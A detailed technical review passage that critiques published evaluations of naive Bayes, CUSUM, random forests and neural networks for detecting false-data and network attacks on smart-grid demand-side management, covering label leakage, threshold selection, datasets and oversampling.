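Precision cannot be calculated because the paper does not give the number of cases in each class. If half the cases were insecure, about 94% of alarms would be correct, but if only 1% were insecure, about 14% would be correct.

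The paper also has more serious omissions. Babar and colleagues name neither the features nor the attacks, although they say the analyst distinguishes between different attacks. They do not explain how they separated training data from test data, so they may have tested the classifier on cases they had used to train it. They ran no other classifier on the same data, so their reason for choosing naive Bayes is untested.

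In their other experiment, they simulated a home network in which users switched appliances on and off at random for five hours, and found that the engine reduced energy consumption. They describe no attack on that network, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would have protected the appliances.

### Labels made from the classifier's own features

The quality measurements in WS-DREAM are not labelled "secure" or "insecure", and Babar and colleagues do not describe a separate source for these labels. They state only that a case counts as secure when its score is at least 0.51, which suggests that they calculated the labels from the features.

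An earlier system makes this more likely. *ARCA-IoT* (Javaid, Afzal and colleagues, 2019), which Babar and Jan co-wrote, describes a nearly identical agent for judging trust between internet-connected devices. The agent also had a provider manager, a consumer manager and an analyst using naive Bayes. Its five classes had cut-offs at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and its training data came from WS-DREAM, this time for 338 consumers and 1,000 services.

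To label the data, Javaid and colleagues scaled each response time and throughput value to between 0 and 1 and compared it with the average for that service. A value equal to the average received a mark of 1, and a value within 0.2 of it received 0.75. Larger differences received 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The average of the marks determined the trust class, and naive Bayes then learned to predict that class from the same marks. It also used service capacity and time of day, but the data set contained neither, so Javaid and colleagues filled them with random values.

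If the response time is 0.1 away from the average and the throughput is 0.5 above it, the marks are 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5, so the label is "fairly trustworthy". Throughput 0.5 below the average would also get 0.25. Treating both directions alike makes sense for spotting dishonest reviews, where exaggerated praise is as suspicious as unfair criticism, but less so for a measured speed, because an unusually fast connection is not evidence of an attack.

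The larger problem is that the labels contain no information beyond the features. Two marks with five possible values each can combine in 25 ways, and the formula assigns a fixed label to each combination. If all 25 are equally common and a score of at least 0.5 counts as trustworthy, naive Bayes gives the correct label for every combination. The classifier would be 100% accurate even if the data contained no attacks. High accuracy in such a test shows only that the classifier has recovered a formula its designers already knew.

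Holding back some cases for testing would not solve this, because the same formula would label those cases too. The classifier would also be unnecessary, because anyone who has the marks can average them to get the label without training or errors.

If the 2020 labels came from the score in this way, the 6% and 7% measure how often naive Bayes disagreed with the formula, not how often it raised false alarms or missed attacks. This is an inference, since the 2020 paper does not spell out its procedure, but nothing in it suggests an independent source of labels.

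A meaningful test needs labels that are not derived from the features. Researchers can insert false prices or commands into normal data and record where they put them, or use incidents that an investigation has confirmed. The label then depends on what someone did to the system, and the test measures whether the classifier can detect it from the features.

Javaid and colleagues came closer to this in separate experiments. They simulated honest consumers and dishonest ones who gave services unfairly bad or good ratings. Because they had programmed the consumers, they knew independently which were dishonest. The system identified the dishonest consumers more accurately as the number of transactions grew. But these were attacks on reputations, and success against them does not show that the system would detect a false electricity price.

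Response time and throughput could mislead a detector in the home. Wi-Fi and ZigBee share the 2.4 gigahertz radio band, and the engine Babar and colleagues propose includes a component to reduce interference between them. If slow responses lowered the security score, this interference could make an uncompromised appliance near the Wi-Fi router look insecure, while a false price that arrived promptly over a good connection would look secure.

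### Related engines from 2018, 2025 and 2026

A predecessor of the 2020 engine used no classifier. Babar, Khan and colleagues, in *A Secured Demand Side Management Engine for Smart Societies* (2018), protected messages with a four-step authentication procedure. A device sends its identification number to a server, which looks up the secret key it shares with that device. The server replies with an encrypted message containing a random number and a temporary session key. The device decrypts the message and returns its own encrypted challenge, which the server answers.

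Babar, Khan and colleagues tested the authentication procedure on small circuit boards and measured its running time, its memory use and the server's response time. These figures are useful for cheap household equipment, but they are not detection rates. Authentication can keep out a stranger who does not have the key, but it would still accept messages from a water heater that an attacker has taken over, because the heater still has its key.

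In *A reliable and secure demand side control*, Harika, Madhavi and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious engine that would forecast demand, schedule loads and protect the grid with encryption, an intrusion detection system and a blockchain, a shared record designed to make later changes visible. They list potential cyberattacks among the scenarios for testing and conclude that their approach is more secure than traditional methods. However, their results cover only the energy use of a television, an air conditioner, a fan, a refrigerator and other loads. They include no detection rate, false-alarm rate or description of an attack.

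Even the energy results may not be independent evidence. The simulation settings have the same values as those in the 2020 paper, including a five-hour run, a light source of 1,799 lumens and a room measuring 3,100 millimetres. The 2020 paper gives a traffic range of 1,001 to 5,001 bytes, and Harika and colleagues give the same range in "base pairs", a unit of DNA length. The 2020 paper is not among their 25 references.

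Pushpa, Narasimharao and colleagues (2026) do report detection figures for the most recent of these designs, in *A privacy-preserving IoT-machine learning framework for optimized and secure demand-side management*. They give an accuracy of 92% for anomaly detection and an AUC of 0.95, where AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases. The closest of the three alternatives they report, a transformer (a type of neural network), reached 90.8% and 0.94.

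The AUC rules out a detector that never raises an alarm, but readers cannot tell what the detector ranked so well. Pushpa and colleagues describe a neural network that forecasts load, but do not explain how a forecast becomes an alarm. They do not describe the anomalies or the source of the labels, and they give no false-alarm rate. In their data statement, they say they created or analysed no new data, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation results they present.

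They also report that their blockchain detected 100% of tampering in simulated attacks. Each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes a stored price, the fingerprint no longer matches, which reveals the change. But if a hacked meter reports one kilowatt-hour instead of four, the blockchain stores the false figure like any other, so it could detect every altered record and still miss every reading that was false when it was recorded.

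These engines suggest a reasonable place for a detector, between receiving a message and acting on it. They don't show how well naive Bayes or any other classifier would detect attacks there, because none of the four papers describes a test in which a classifier had to distinguish false prices or hijacked appliances from normal operation. Naive Bayes might still do well in such a test, but the 93% figure from 2020 can't be used to predict its recall and should not be ranked against results from studies that simulated attacks on prices or loads.

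## A simulated test on false prices and manipulated loads

In *Modeling and Detection of Future Cyber-Enabled DSM Data Attacks using Supervised Learning*, Hatalis, Venkitasubramaniam and Kishore (2019) added known amounts of electricity use to a simulated neighbourhood and recorded when they did so. The attack labels therefore did not depend on the classifier's features. They compared five supervised classifiers, including naive Bayes, with two statistical detectors. Naive Bayes detected every attacked hour in one scenario but missed almost half in another. Its accuracy never exceeded that of CUSUM, a change-point detector that needs no examples of attacks.

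### Two hundred homes from seven

Hatalis and colleagues based the simulation on real readings from the Smart* project, which recorded the power use of seven homes every minute from 2014 to 2016. They converted the readings to hourly consumption, then created each simulated home by picking one of the seven and joining randomly chosen days from its record, with repeats allowed. This technique, the block bootstrap, keeps each day intact, so a simulated home still has its morning and evening peaks. The 200 simulated homes together used an average of 332 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour before any demand management.

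Drawing days at random probably makes attacks easier to detect than they would be in practice. In a real neighbourhood, a heatwave raises consumption in every home at once. If the simulation draws days separately for each home, as the description suggests, one home's hottest day can coincide with another's mildest. The total then varies less than it would in reality, so an added load stands out more.

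### Prices and participation

Each home has a base consumption φ, which it would use without demand management. A share κ of it, the participation level, reacts to the price *P*:

consumption = κφ*P*^ε + (1 − κ)φ

Hatalis and colleagues set the elasticity ε to −1, so doubling the price halves the flexible part. The utility wants total consumption to be 200 kWh in every hour. It forecasts base demand, simply by assuming that the next hour will be like the last one, and sets the price:

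*P* = (target / forecast)^(1/ε)

With an elasticity of −1, the price is the forecast divided by the target. If the forecast is 300 kWh and the target is 200, the price is 1.5. At a participation level of 0.5, the flexible half of the load falls from 150 kWh to 100 and the other half stays at 150, for a total of 250. Only full participation would bring the total down to 200. In the simulation, average consumption fell from 332 kWh to 269 at a participation level of 0.5 and to 208 at 0.99.

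This rule sets the price from forecast base demand and ignores what customers used, so it has no true feedback. A second rule adds feedback through a penalty. If consumption was 50 kWh above the 200 kWh target in the last hour, the utility aims for 150 kWh in the next. This rule reduced average consumption to 246 kWh at a level of 0.5, but at 0.99 it made prices and demand swing sharply from hour to hour. The swings come from the same overcorrection that Tan and colleagues analysed.

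### One attack standing in for two

Hatalis and colleagues proved that any false price has the same effect on consumption as some direct change in load made by controlling appliances, and vice versa. They therefore simulated only direct changes in load.

The proof has limits. A false price has no effect on a home with nothing under automatic control, and it cannot push consumption below the part that does not respond to prices. The false price needed may also be implausible. Suppose base demand is at its average of 332 kWh, the true price follows the first rule, and the attacker wants to add 150 kWh by sending every home a false price. That price has to be about 55% of the true one at a participation level of 0.9, but about 12% at a level of 0.1, which a simple check on the price message could catch. The equivalence holds for a detector that uses only consumption data, as all seven did in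 this test.

Each of the three attack patterns raises demand:

- A **gradual** change adds 5 kWh in the first hour, 10 in the second, and so on.
- A **sudden** change adds 150 kWh in every hour.
- **Isolated** changes add between 100 and 300 kWh in five separate hours and nothing in between.

These are large attacks. Average consumption at a participation level of 0.1 should be roughly 320 kWh an hour, so the sudden change raises it by almost half.

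### What the classifiers learned from

The classifiers' 24 features were the neighbourhood's total consumption in each of 24 consecutive hours. Judging by the number of training examples, the last of these was the hour to be classified. The features did not include price, temperature or time of day. Hourly loads are correlated, which makes them difficult for naive Bayes.

For training, Hatalis and colleagues simulated 28 days without attacks and labelled them normal. They then copied those days, divided the copy into three parts, added one attack pattern to each part at random strengths, and labelled every hour in the copy as an attack. This produced 1,298 training examples, about half of them attacks.

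The labels fit gradual and sudden changes, which affect every hour once they begin, but not isolated changes, which leave most hours untouched. The classifiers therefore learned to treat ordinary hours near an isolated change as attack hours, while the test counted alarms in those hours as false.

Each of the six test scenarios lasted 48 hours and combined one of the three attack patterns with a participation level of 0.1 or 0.9. The first day was normal, and the attack took place on the second. According to the paper, gradual and sudden attacks lasted 24 hours, but the published percentages fit only if 25 of the 48 hours counted as attacked.

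### How CUSUM judges the same hours

CUSUM keeps a running total of forecast errors. Hatalis and colleagues fitted a seasonal forecasting model to the 28 normal days, used it to predict the next 48 hours, and subtracted the predictions from the simulated consumption. With *x* for the error, *k* for the noise allowance and *g* for the running total, each step is:

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

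In this version, the total also returns to zero whenever it crosses the limit and sets off an alarm.

Suppose the allowance is 20 kWh, the limit is 80, and the forecast would be perfect without the attack (these numbers are invented). A sudden increase of 150 kWh takes the total to 130 and sets off an alarm in the first hour. An increase that grows by 5 kWh each hour adds nothing to the total for four hours, because the errors do not exceed the allowance. The total then rises to 5, 15, 30, 50 and 75, and passes the limit in the tenth hour at 105. The next alarm comes three hours after the reset.

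Because the running total resets after the first alarm, scoring by the hour counts the two silent hours that follow as missed attacks, although the operator already knows about the attack. This form of CUSUM also reacts only to unexpectedly high consumption. To catch an attack that lowers demand, it would need a second running total for errors in the other direction.

The attack could not distort the forecast because the whole forecast was based on data from attack-free days. A utility that updated its forecast every hour would lose some of that protection, since a slow attack would gradually enter the data used for the forecast. Hatalis and colleagues also found that the forecast errors did not follow a Gaussian distribution at the extremes, contrary to the assumption behind both statistical detectors, but still used them.

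### The results

Each cell gives accuracy, recall and precision as percentages, in that order. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm, calculated from the number of attacked hours.

| Change in load, participation | Gaussian naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Random forest | CUSUM | Never alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, 0.1 | 70.8 / 88 / 66.7 | 89.6 / 92 / 88.5 | 77.1 / 56 / 100 | 83.3 / 80 / 87.0 | 47.9 |
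| Gradual, 0.9 | 79.2 / 60 / 100 | 87.5 / 89 / 88.0 | 77.1 / 56 / 100 | 87.5 / 84 / 91.3 | 47.9 |
| Sudden, 0.1 | 77.1 / 56 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97.9 / 96 / 100 | 95.8 / 96 / 96.0 | 47.9 |
| Sudden, 0.9 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 93.8 / 88 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 47.9 |
| Isolated, 0.1 | 75.0 / 80 / 26.7 | 87.5 / 80 / 44.4 | 64.6 / 80 / 20.0 | 95.8 / 100 / 71.4 | 89.6 |
| Isolated, 0.9 | 72.9 / 80 / 25.0 | 75.0 / 80 / 26.7 | 60.4 / 80 / 18.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89.6 |

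For sudden changes, naive Bayes caught 14 of 25 attack hours at low participation (56% recall) and all 25 at high participation, with no false alarms in either case. The paper does not report which 11 hours the classifier missed. They may have been the first ones, because early in an attack most of the 24 features still describe normal hours. If so, the operator would have learned of a 150 kWh surge almost half a day late.

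With isolated changes at low participation, five of the 48 hours were attacked. Naive Bayes had a recall of 80%, so it caught four of them. Its precision was 26.7%, so it raised 15 alarms, 11 of them false. It therefore judged 32 of the 43 normal hours correctly, and its accuracy was (4 + 32) / 48, or 75%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right in all 43 normal hours and have an accuracy of 89.6%, higher than any of the five supervised classifiers. CUSUM caught all five attacked hours with two false alarms, for an accuracy of 95.8%.

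Macro-F1 is 0.47 for the silent detector, 0.62 for naive Bayes and 0.90 for CUSUM. Naive Bayes detected some attacks but raised nearly three false alarms for every correct one.

Some of the false alarms come from the way the test defines an attack. An isolated change stays among the 24 features for the next 23 hours, so a classifier trained to treat the hours around such a change as an attack will keep raising alarms. The other statistical detector, a generalised likelihood ratio test, probably had the same problem. It averages forecast errors over a window and raises an alarm if the average is too high. On isolated changes it caught four attacked hours and raised 19 false alarms, which are exactly the counts it would get if it missed the first attacked hour and then raised an alarm every hour until the end of the test. CUSUM largely avoids this problem because it resets its total after each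 alarm.

The comparison on isolated changes is therefore somewhat unfair to the classifiers. An operator might not mind an alarm an hour after a real attack, and better training labels might have prevented many of these late alarms.

### Do supervised classifiers match the sequential detectors?

In the results table from Hatalis and colleagues, the five supervised classifiers averaged 78% accuracy over the six scenarios. The two sequential detectors, CUSUM and the likelihood ratio test, which process readings one after another, averaged 87%. Leaving out the neural network, by far the weakest classifier, raises the classifiers' average only to 83%. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the classifiers performed on average as well as or better than the sequential detectors.

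The conclusion holds better for particular methods on particular attacks. Excluding the isolated changes, logistic regression averaged 94%, gradient boosting 92% and CUSUM just under 92%. The gap between logistic regression and CUSUM is five hours out of 192. Naive Bayes averaged 82% on the same scenarios. Across all six scenarios, naive Bayes judged 228 of 288 hours correctly, compared with 259 for logistic regression and 270 for CUSUM. The classifiers also had the advantage of training on the same three attack patterns used in the test.

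The test includes only five attacked hours, too few to rank the methods with confidence. Each hour accounts for 20 percentage points of recall. Even if the hours were independent, catching four of five would be compatible with a true recall between about 28% and 99%. Hatalis and colleagues report one two-day test series for each scenario, although a simulation can easily produce thousands of days. Repeating the test would have shown how much of the difference between methods was due to chance.

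They also chose each detector's alarm threshold from its results on the test data. For every scenario, they plotted recall against the false-alarm rate and picked the point closest to perfect detection. A real operator would have to set the threshold before the attack, without knowing which pattern to expect, so all the figures are probably too favourable. This method also gives equal weight to recall and the false-alarm rate, which helps explain why so many detectors had high false-alarm rates when only five hours were attacked. Choosing thresholds this way may also have hidden much of the harm that double counting does to naive Bayes.

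All the classifiers ran with scikit-learn's default settings, which may have hurt the neural network most. Its accuracy on isolated changes was 20.8% at low participation and 14.6% at high participation, where it raised an alarm in 44 of 48 hours. Neural networks usually need their inputs rescaled to a small range, and the paper mentions no such step. Hatalis and colleagues took the gap between logistic regression and the neural network as evidence that linear methods work better than nonlinear ones, but an untuned network represents nonlinear methods poorly. Gradient boosting, which is also nonlinear, came close to logistic regression on gradual and sudden changes.

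### Does participation make attacks easier to detect?

Another conclusion was that detection is more accurate when more of the load is under automatic control. But across the seven detectors and three attack patterns, accuracy at a participation level of 0.9 was higher in nine cases, lower in eight and unchanged in four.

*Modeling and Detection of Future Cyber-Enabled DSM Data Attacks* (Hatalis, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the study, kept the same figures but limited the claim to gradual and sudden changes, where it fits better. It added that the improvement appears especially with supervised classifiers, but on those two patterns accuracy rose in only four of ten comparisons for the classifiers, compared with all four for the sequential detectors. It also describes isolated changes as the hardest to detect with any method, although CUSUM detected them more accurately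 than gradual ones.

Where higher participation improved detection, the more likely reason is that demand management flattens normal consumption, not that combined attacks are larger, as the 2019 paper claims. The listed test attacks are equally large at both participation levels. With perfect forecasts and the first pricing rule, a participation level of 0.1 leaves nine tenths of the natural rise and fall in demand, while a level of 0.9 leaves one tenth. At the higher level, the same 150 kWh attack would be much easier to tell from an ordinary evening peak, especially for a classifier that does not know the time of day. This would explain the jump in naive Bayes' recall from 56% to 100%.

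The 2020 version added a comparison of two statistical detectors, the likelihood ratio test and one based on the Mann–Whitney test. The results bear on how many homes a utility should monitor together. The Mann–Whitney detector splits a window of readings at every possible point and counts how often a later reading exceeds an earlier one. It does not assume a Gaussian distribution, and Hatalis and colleagues found it worked better for small groups of users. In a large group, individual habits average out and forecast errors look more Gaussian, which suits the likelihood ratio test.

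### Larger tests on demand forecasts

Dayaratne, Rudolph and colleagues (2023), in *Guarding the Grid*, tested naive Bayes on far more cases and a subtler attack. In their system, each home tells the utility in advance when it expects to use electricity. An attacker who wants to run an appliance cheaply at six in the evening reports extra demand for that time. The utility's planned price rises, and other homes postpone their water heaters. Since the extra demand never materialises and bills depend on actual consumption, the attacker pays a lower price. In their simulations, this cut the cost of running the attacker's device by an average of 17.7% if nobody corrected the forecast.

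They used appliance data from 168 homes in Austin, Texas, recorded over three summer months in 2017. Each case was a community-wide forecast with one value for each half-hour of the day. The false demand was 0.01% to 2.5% of the day's total. An attacker who adds 0.1% of a day's demand to a single half-hour raises that half-hour's demand by about 5% on average, far less than the surges in the 200-home simulation.

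The test set contained 91,659 forecasts, of which 4,946 were attacked:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with k-means clustering | 93.58% | 41.49% | 46.36% | 43.79% | 3.73% |
| Spectral residual | 90.38% | 13.99% | 15.20% | 14.57% | 5.33% |
| Spectral residual with clustering | 95.39% | 54.61% | 86.53% | 66.96% | 4.10% |
| Convolutional neural network | 97.54% | 94.42% | 57.84% | 71.74% | 0.19% |

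Naive Bayes was again less accurate than a detector that never raises an alarm, which would be 94.6% accurate. Naive Bayes caught about 2,290 attacks and raised about 3,230 false alarms. The version tested used k-means clustering, which groups similar forecasts, so the result does not apply directly to plain naive Bayes.

The convolutional network slides small filters along the 48 half-hourly values and learns which local shapes indicate an attack. It raised only about 165 false alarms but missed more than 2,000 attacks. The clustered spectral residual method, which needs no attack examples, subtracts the most similar typical day from the forecast, uses a Fourier transform to suppress regular patterns in the remainder, and looks for a spike. It caught far more attacks than the network but raised about 3,550 false alarms. As in the earlier simulation, a method that compares demand with expected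 demand performed well without attack labels. A utility that can check a suspicious forecast cheaply might prefer the spectral method, while one that has to send out an inspector would probably choose the network.

The 277,752 forecasts in the full data set came from only 92 real days. Dayaratne and colleagues created about 3,000 variants of each day by changing the starting times of randomly chosen appliances. They do not say whether they kept all variants of a day together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the supervised detectors may have been tested on near-copies of their training examples.

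### Neural networks and a misleading name

More recent detectors for household demand data mostly use neural networks. Sen and Basnet (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Detection and Multi-Class Classification of FDI Attacks*, trained a small neural network on four features (energy use, cost, hour and day of the month). It was 97.68% accurate on a simulated year of ten-minute readings from a household. Attacks covered half of that year, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 50% accurate.

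The design of the data makes the high figure hard to interpret. The year had six normal months, three months with sharp attacks at peak hours and three with gradual ones. Heating and cooling also change with the seasons, so the network may have learned to recognise the season as well as the attack. A test with attacks scattered through the year would separate the two effects. Sen and Basnet also trained a second, more complex network to tell the three kinds of data apart. It misclassified 8.2% of the sharp attacks and about 21% of the gradual ones, mostly as normal. Gradual changes were also difficult to detect with CUSUM, because at each step they look like ordinary variation.

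In *Deep learning for active detection of FDIAs to defend distributed demand response*, Tirulo and Chauhan (2024) report that a convolutional network outperformed traditional methods on labelled consumption data from Austin. In *Bayesian-Optimized Deep Learning for Adaptive Real-Time FDIA Detection*, Tirulo, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) later combined a convolutional network with one that processes the time series forwards and backwards. On 377,000 half-hourly forecasts from 290 US households, this detector reached an accuracy of 99.26% and an F1 of 93.16%, and took 1.2 milliseconds per case.

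"Bayesian-optimized" refers to how Tirulo and colleagues chose the detector's settings, such as the number of layers or the size of the filters. Training a network for every combination would take too long, so a program tries a few, uses Bayes' rule to estimate how well the untried ones would do and how uncertain each estimate is, and picks the most promising one to try next. Tirulo and colleagues used this method to balance accuracy against speed. The detector that checks the forecasts is a neural network, not naive Bayes, and does not assume that the half-hourly values are independent, so the result is no evidence for or against naive Bayes.

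The F1 score is more informative than the accuracy. If it refers to the attack class, the two figures together imply that 5% to 6% of the forecasts were attacked, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 94% or 95% of the time. An F1 of 93.16% is still far above the 71.74% of the convolutional network that Dayaratne and colleagues tested.

Tirulo and colleagues state that their detector exceeded the strongest alternative by 21.4%. Those two F1 scores differ by 21.42 percentage points, so the alternative may well have been the 2023 network. If they took its score from the earlier paper instead of running it again on their own data, the two scores come from different datasets, one with 168 homes and the other with 290, and some of the improvement could come from the data.

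## Classifiers that watch meter and control-network traffic

A detector can examine the network traffic that carries prices, readings and commands instead of looking for unusual demand. In tests on such traffic, naive Bayes usually ranks last or close to last, and random forests usually rank first. Nearly all the scores come from old computer-network data or laboratory testbeds, and the way researchers prepared the data probably inflated some of the highest scores.

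### From a packet to an alarm

An intruder can restart a substation device by sending it a forged command over DNP3, a protocol that utilities, especially in North America, use to monitor and control their equipment. The attack works because the basic protocol does not check who sent a command. Alani, Mauri and Damiani describe a detector for attacks of this kind in *A Two-Stage Cyber Attack Detection and Classification System for Smart Grids*.

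A small program copies each packet that passes a point on the network. Another program groups the packets of each connection into a flow and turns the flow into a list of features, such as the number of packets in each direction, their average size and the time between them. A random forest uses these features to classify the flow as normal or attack. For attacks, a gradient-boosting model then picks the most likely of eight known types, so the alarm can show the operator the type, such as a restart command.

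The features don't include prices or kilowatt-hours, so a false meter reading in a message of the usual length doesn't change any of them. A classifier that watches traffic can detect only the break-in that made the false reading possible.

Alani and colleagues' classifier took 6.12 microseconds per flow on a desktop computer. Extracting a flow's features can take far longer, because the program that does this may wait up to 120 seconds for further packets, and the device may already have restarted by then.

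### Where the detector sits

Lazim and Ali (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks*, divide the route from appliance to utility into three networks. The home area network links appliances to the meter, the neighbourhood area network links the meter to the concentrator, and the wide area network links the concentrator to the utility's servers, known as the head-end.

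*Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (El Mrabet, Ezzari and colleagues, 2020) proposes placing detectors on both the devices and the links between them. A host-based detector runs on a meter or head-end server and checks that device's programs, files and system logs. A network-based detector inspects the traffic, so it can raise an alarm before an intruder gets into a device.

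A detector's location limits which attacks it can find. A detector at the head-end receives traffic from thousands of meters, but not a command that a hijacked phone sends to a water heater over the home network. A detector inside the home could catch that command, but Lazim and Ali note that the home network has little computing power and storage.

### Two comparisons from 2020

El Mrabet and colleagues compared four classifiers on a random sample of 25,191 connections from NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a 1999 collection of network connections. Each connection has 41 features and a label. They do not state how they divided the sample into training and test data.

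| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Time for 5,500 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.2% | 9.3% | 90.64% | 0.03 s |
| Decision tree | 98% | between 0.5% and 9.3% | 98.41% | 0.21 s |
| Support vector machine | 97.5% | between 0.5% and 9.3% | 97.89% | 0.91 s |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 0.5% | 99.48% | 1.04 s |

The paper reports recall for 2,000 connections, false alarms for 5,000 and accuracy for 3,500. It gives exact false-alarm rates only for the best and worst methods.

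False alarms are the most serious problem for naive Bayes. It would flag 930 out of 10,000 normal connections, compared with 50 for the random forest. Its speed advantage matters less than it appears to in the table, because even the forest needs only about a fifth of a millisecond per connection. The accuracy of naive Bayes also fell as the number of connections grew, while that of the other methods stayed almost constant.

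In the companion study, El Mrabet, Ezzari and colleagues added a neural network and used 100,768 NSL-KDD records. They tested the classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The random forest reached 99.3% accuracy, naive Bayes 88.9% and the support vector machine 61.7%. The comparison does not include recall, false-alarm rate or computing time.

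The neural network's score is uncertain. The results table and the conclusion give 99.5%, the text beside the table gives 95.5%, and an earlier experiment with the same two layers of five units gives 97.1%. At either lower figure, the random forest would have scored highest.

The support vector machine's result is also odd, since the same method reached almost 98% in the other study. The cause may be its settings or the way the researchers turned categories into numbers. They coded the network services as 15 to 80, which puts the services in an arbitrary order and makes some look more alike than others.

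### What the recordings contain

The original collection, KDD Cup 99, holds about 5.2 million connections gathered at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Many are duplicates, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine with traffic, make up 79% of the training set. NSL-KDD leaves out the duplicates and has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records.

The official test part is harder than the training part because it contains a larger share of rare attacks. Unauthorised access from another machine rises from 0.7% of records to 7.3%, and attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights rise from 0.08% to 5.8%. The 2020 comparison used 25,191 connections, almost exactly a fifth of the training part, so the four classifiers were probably not tested on the harder records.

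El Mrabet, Ezzari and colleagues defend the use of NSL-KDD because most grid protocols run over TCP/IP, as ordinary internet traffic does. Alani and Baker (2023), in *A Survey of Smart Grid Intrusion Detection Datasets*, call the dataset obsolete. They describe grid traffic as short bursts of control information, slow and steady flows of measurements, and commands specific to each protocol. NSL-KDD is relevant to floods and scans, which work much the same way on any TCP/IP network, but it doesn't help detect a forged DNP3 restart command. Researchers still use NSL-KDD, for instance in *Deteccion de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025).

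Two newer datasets do contain traffic from grid protocols. *DNP3 Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Radoglou-Grammatikis, Kelli and colleagues, 2022) contains nine attacks recorded on a laboratory network. *IEC 60870-5-104 Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Radoglou-Grammatikis, Lagkas and colleagues, 2022), also recorded on a laboratory network, contains twelve attacks on IEC 60870-5-104, another protocol for controlling grid equipment remotely.

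| Dataset | Date | Source of the traffic | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Late 1990s, cleaned in 2009 | Conventional computer network | Normal or one of four attack categories |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Traffic generator in a university laboratory | Normal or one of nine attack types |
| DNP3 | May 2020 | Testbed with eight field devices, a control station and three attackers | Normal or the type of attack |
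| IEC 60870-5-104 | April to June 2020 | Testbed with five simulated and two real field devices, a control station and three attackers | Normal or the type of attack |

None of the four datasets contains traffic from a working electricity grid. The labels in the two testbed datasets are well founded, because the researchers launched every attack themselves and recorded the date. But each attack ran for two or four hours in its own session, so a classifier may partly learn to recognise the session rather than the attack, much as Sen and Basnet's household detector may have learned to recognise the season.

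The testbeds also leave out the traffic closest to demand management. Alani and Baker describe two protocols, OpenADR and IEEE 2030.5, that carry prices and demand-response information between the grid and its customers. None of the datasets they review includes either protocol.

### The two-stage detector for DNP3

Alani and colleagues trained their detector on the DNP3 dataset. They excluded one attack because its files lacked some of the features, which left 40,420 flows, 26,040 of them attacks. They also removed network addresses, since a classifier could otherwise memorise which machines belonged to the attackers. They trained on 75% of the data and tested on the rest.

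| F1 for detecting attacks | 96 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Decision tree | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Logistic regression | 0.946 | 0.572 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.576 | 0.572 |

The F1 of 0.9976 in the paper's abstract is for the random forest with all 96 features. The version intended for use has only 12 features, which cuts the time per flow by more than half. Its F1 is 0.9950, its false-alarm rate 0.57% and its recall 99.57%. Gradient boosting identified the type of attack with an F1 of 0.9883. Its main error was confusing partial restarts and requests for diagnostic information, which happened in about 5% of cases.

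Naive Bayes classified 63% of cases correctly on data where guessing would get half right. The features probably suit it badly. Counts and waiting times often include a few very large values, which a Gaussian curve fits poorly. The features also include four measures of packet size (maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation), which leads to double counting.

### Copied and synthetic records

Classifiers often learn little about a class with few examples. NSL-KDD's training part has only 105 attempts to gain administrator rights, against 67,343 normal connections. Oversampling adds examples of the rarer class, either by copying existing ones or by creating new ones. The best-known method for creating them is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique. It picks a rare case *a* and one of its nearest neighbours *b* from the same class, and places a new case at a random point between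 them:

new case = *a* + *r*(*b* − *a*), with *r* between 0 and 1

Suppose one attack flow has 10 packets and lasts 2 seconds, and a similar one has 20 packets and lasts 6 seconds. With *r* = 0.25, the synthetic flow has 12.5 packets and lasts 3 seconds. No real flow has half a packet, but the synthetic flow may still help a classifier learn the region where attacks lie. Interpolation is a bigger problem for categories such as protocol. El Mrabet, Ezzari and colleagues coded TCP as 2, UDP as 3 and ICMP as 4, so a case halfway between a TCP attack and an ICMP attack would become a UDP attack.

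Researchers should set the test data aside before oversampling, and oversample only the training data. If they oversample first, the training data can include copies of test cases or synthetic cases made from them. The classifier is then tested on cases identical or very similar to ones it was trained on. In cross-validation, they have to repeat the oversampling within each round, using only that round's training data.

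Alani and colleagues balanced the classes before splitting off the test set, when they should have split first. Normal flows were the smaller class, so the team added copies of randomly chosen ones, 11,660 in all, until both classes had 26,040 flows. If every flow was equally likely to be copied, about 64% of the normal flows in the test set had an exact duplicate in the training set.

A random forest can memorise individual cases, so it probably classified nearly all of these duplicates correctly. If all its false alarms fell on the remaining 36%, its false-alarm rate on new normal flows would be about 1.6% instead of 0.57%. The second stage has the same flaw, since 43% of its 46,080 flows were duplicates. Ten-fold cross-validation gave similar scores, but it can't detect this problem if the duplicates were already in the data.

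Duplicates help Gaussian naive Bayes very little because it does not store individual cases. The leak therefore exaggerates the forest's lead but is far too small to explain the gap between 0.998 and 0.576.

Oversampling also distorts the prior in naive Bayes, even when it is done after the training and test data are split. If attacks make up 1% of real traffic but half of the balanced training data, every log-odds score is too high by about 4.6 (natural log), and the detector raises far too many alarms unless someone corrects the prior or the threshold.

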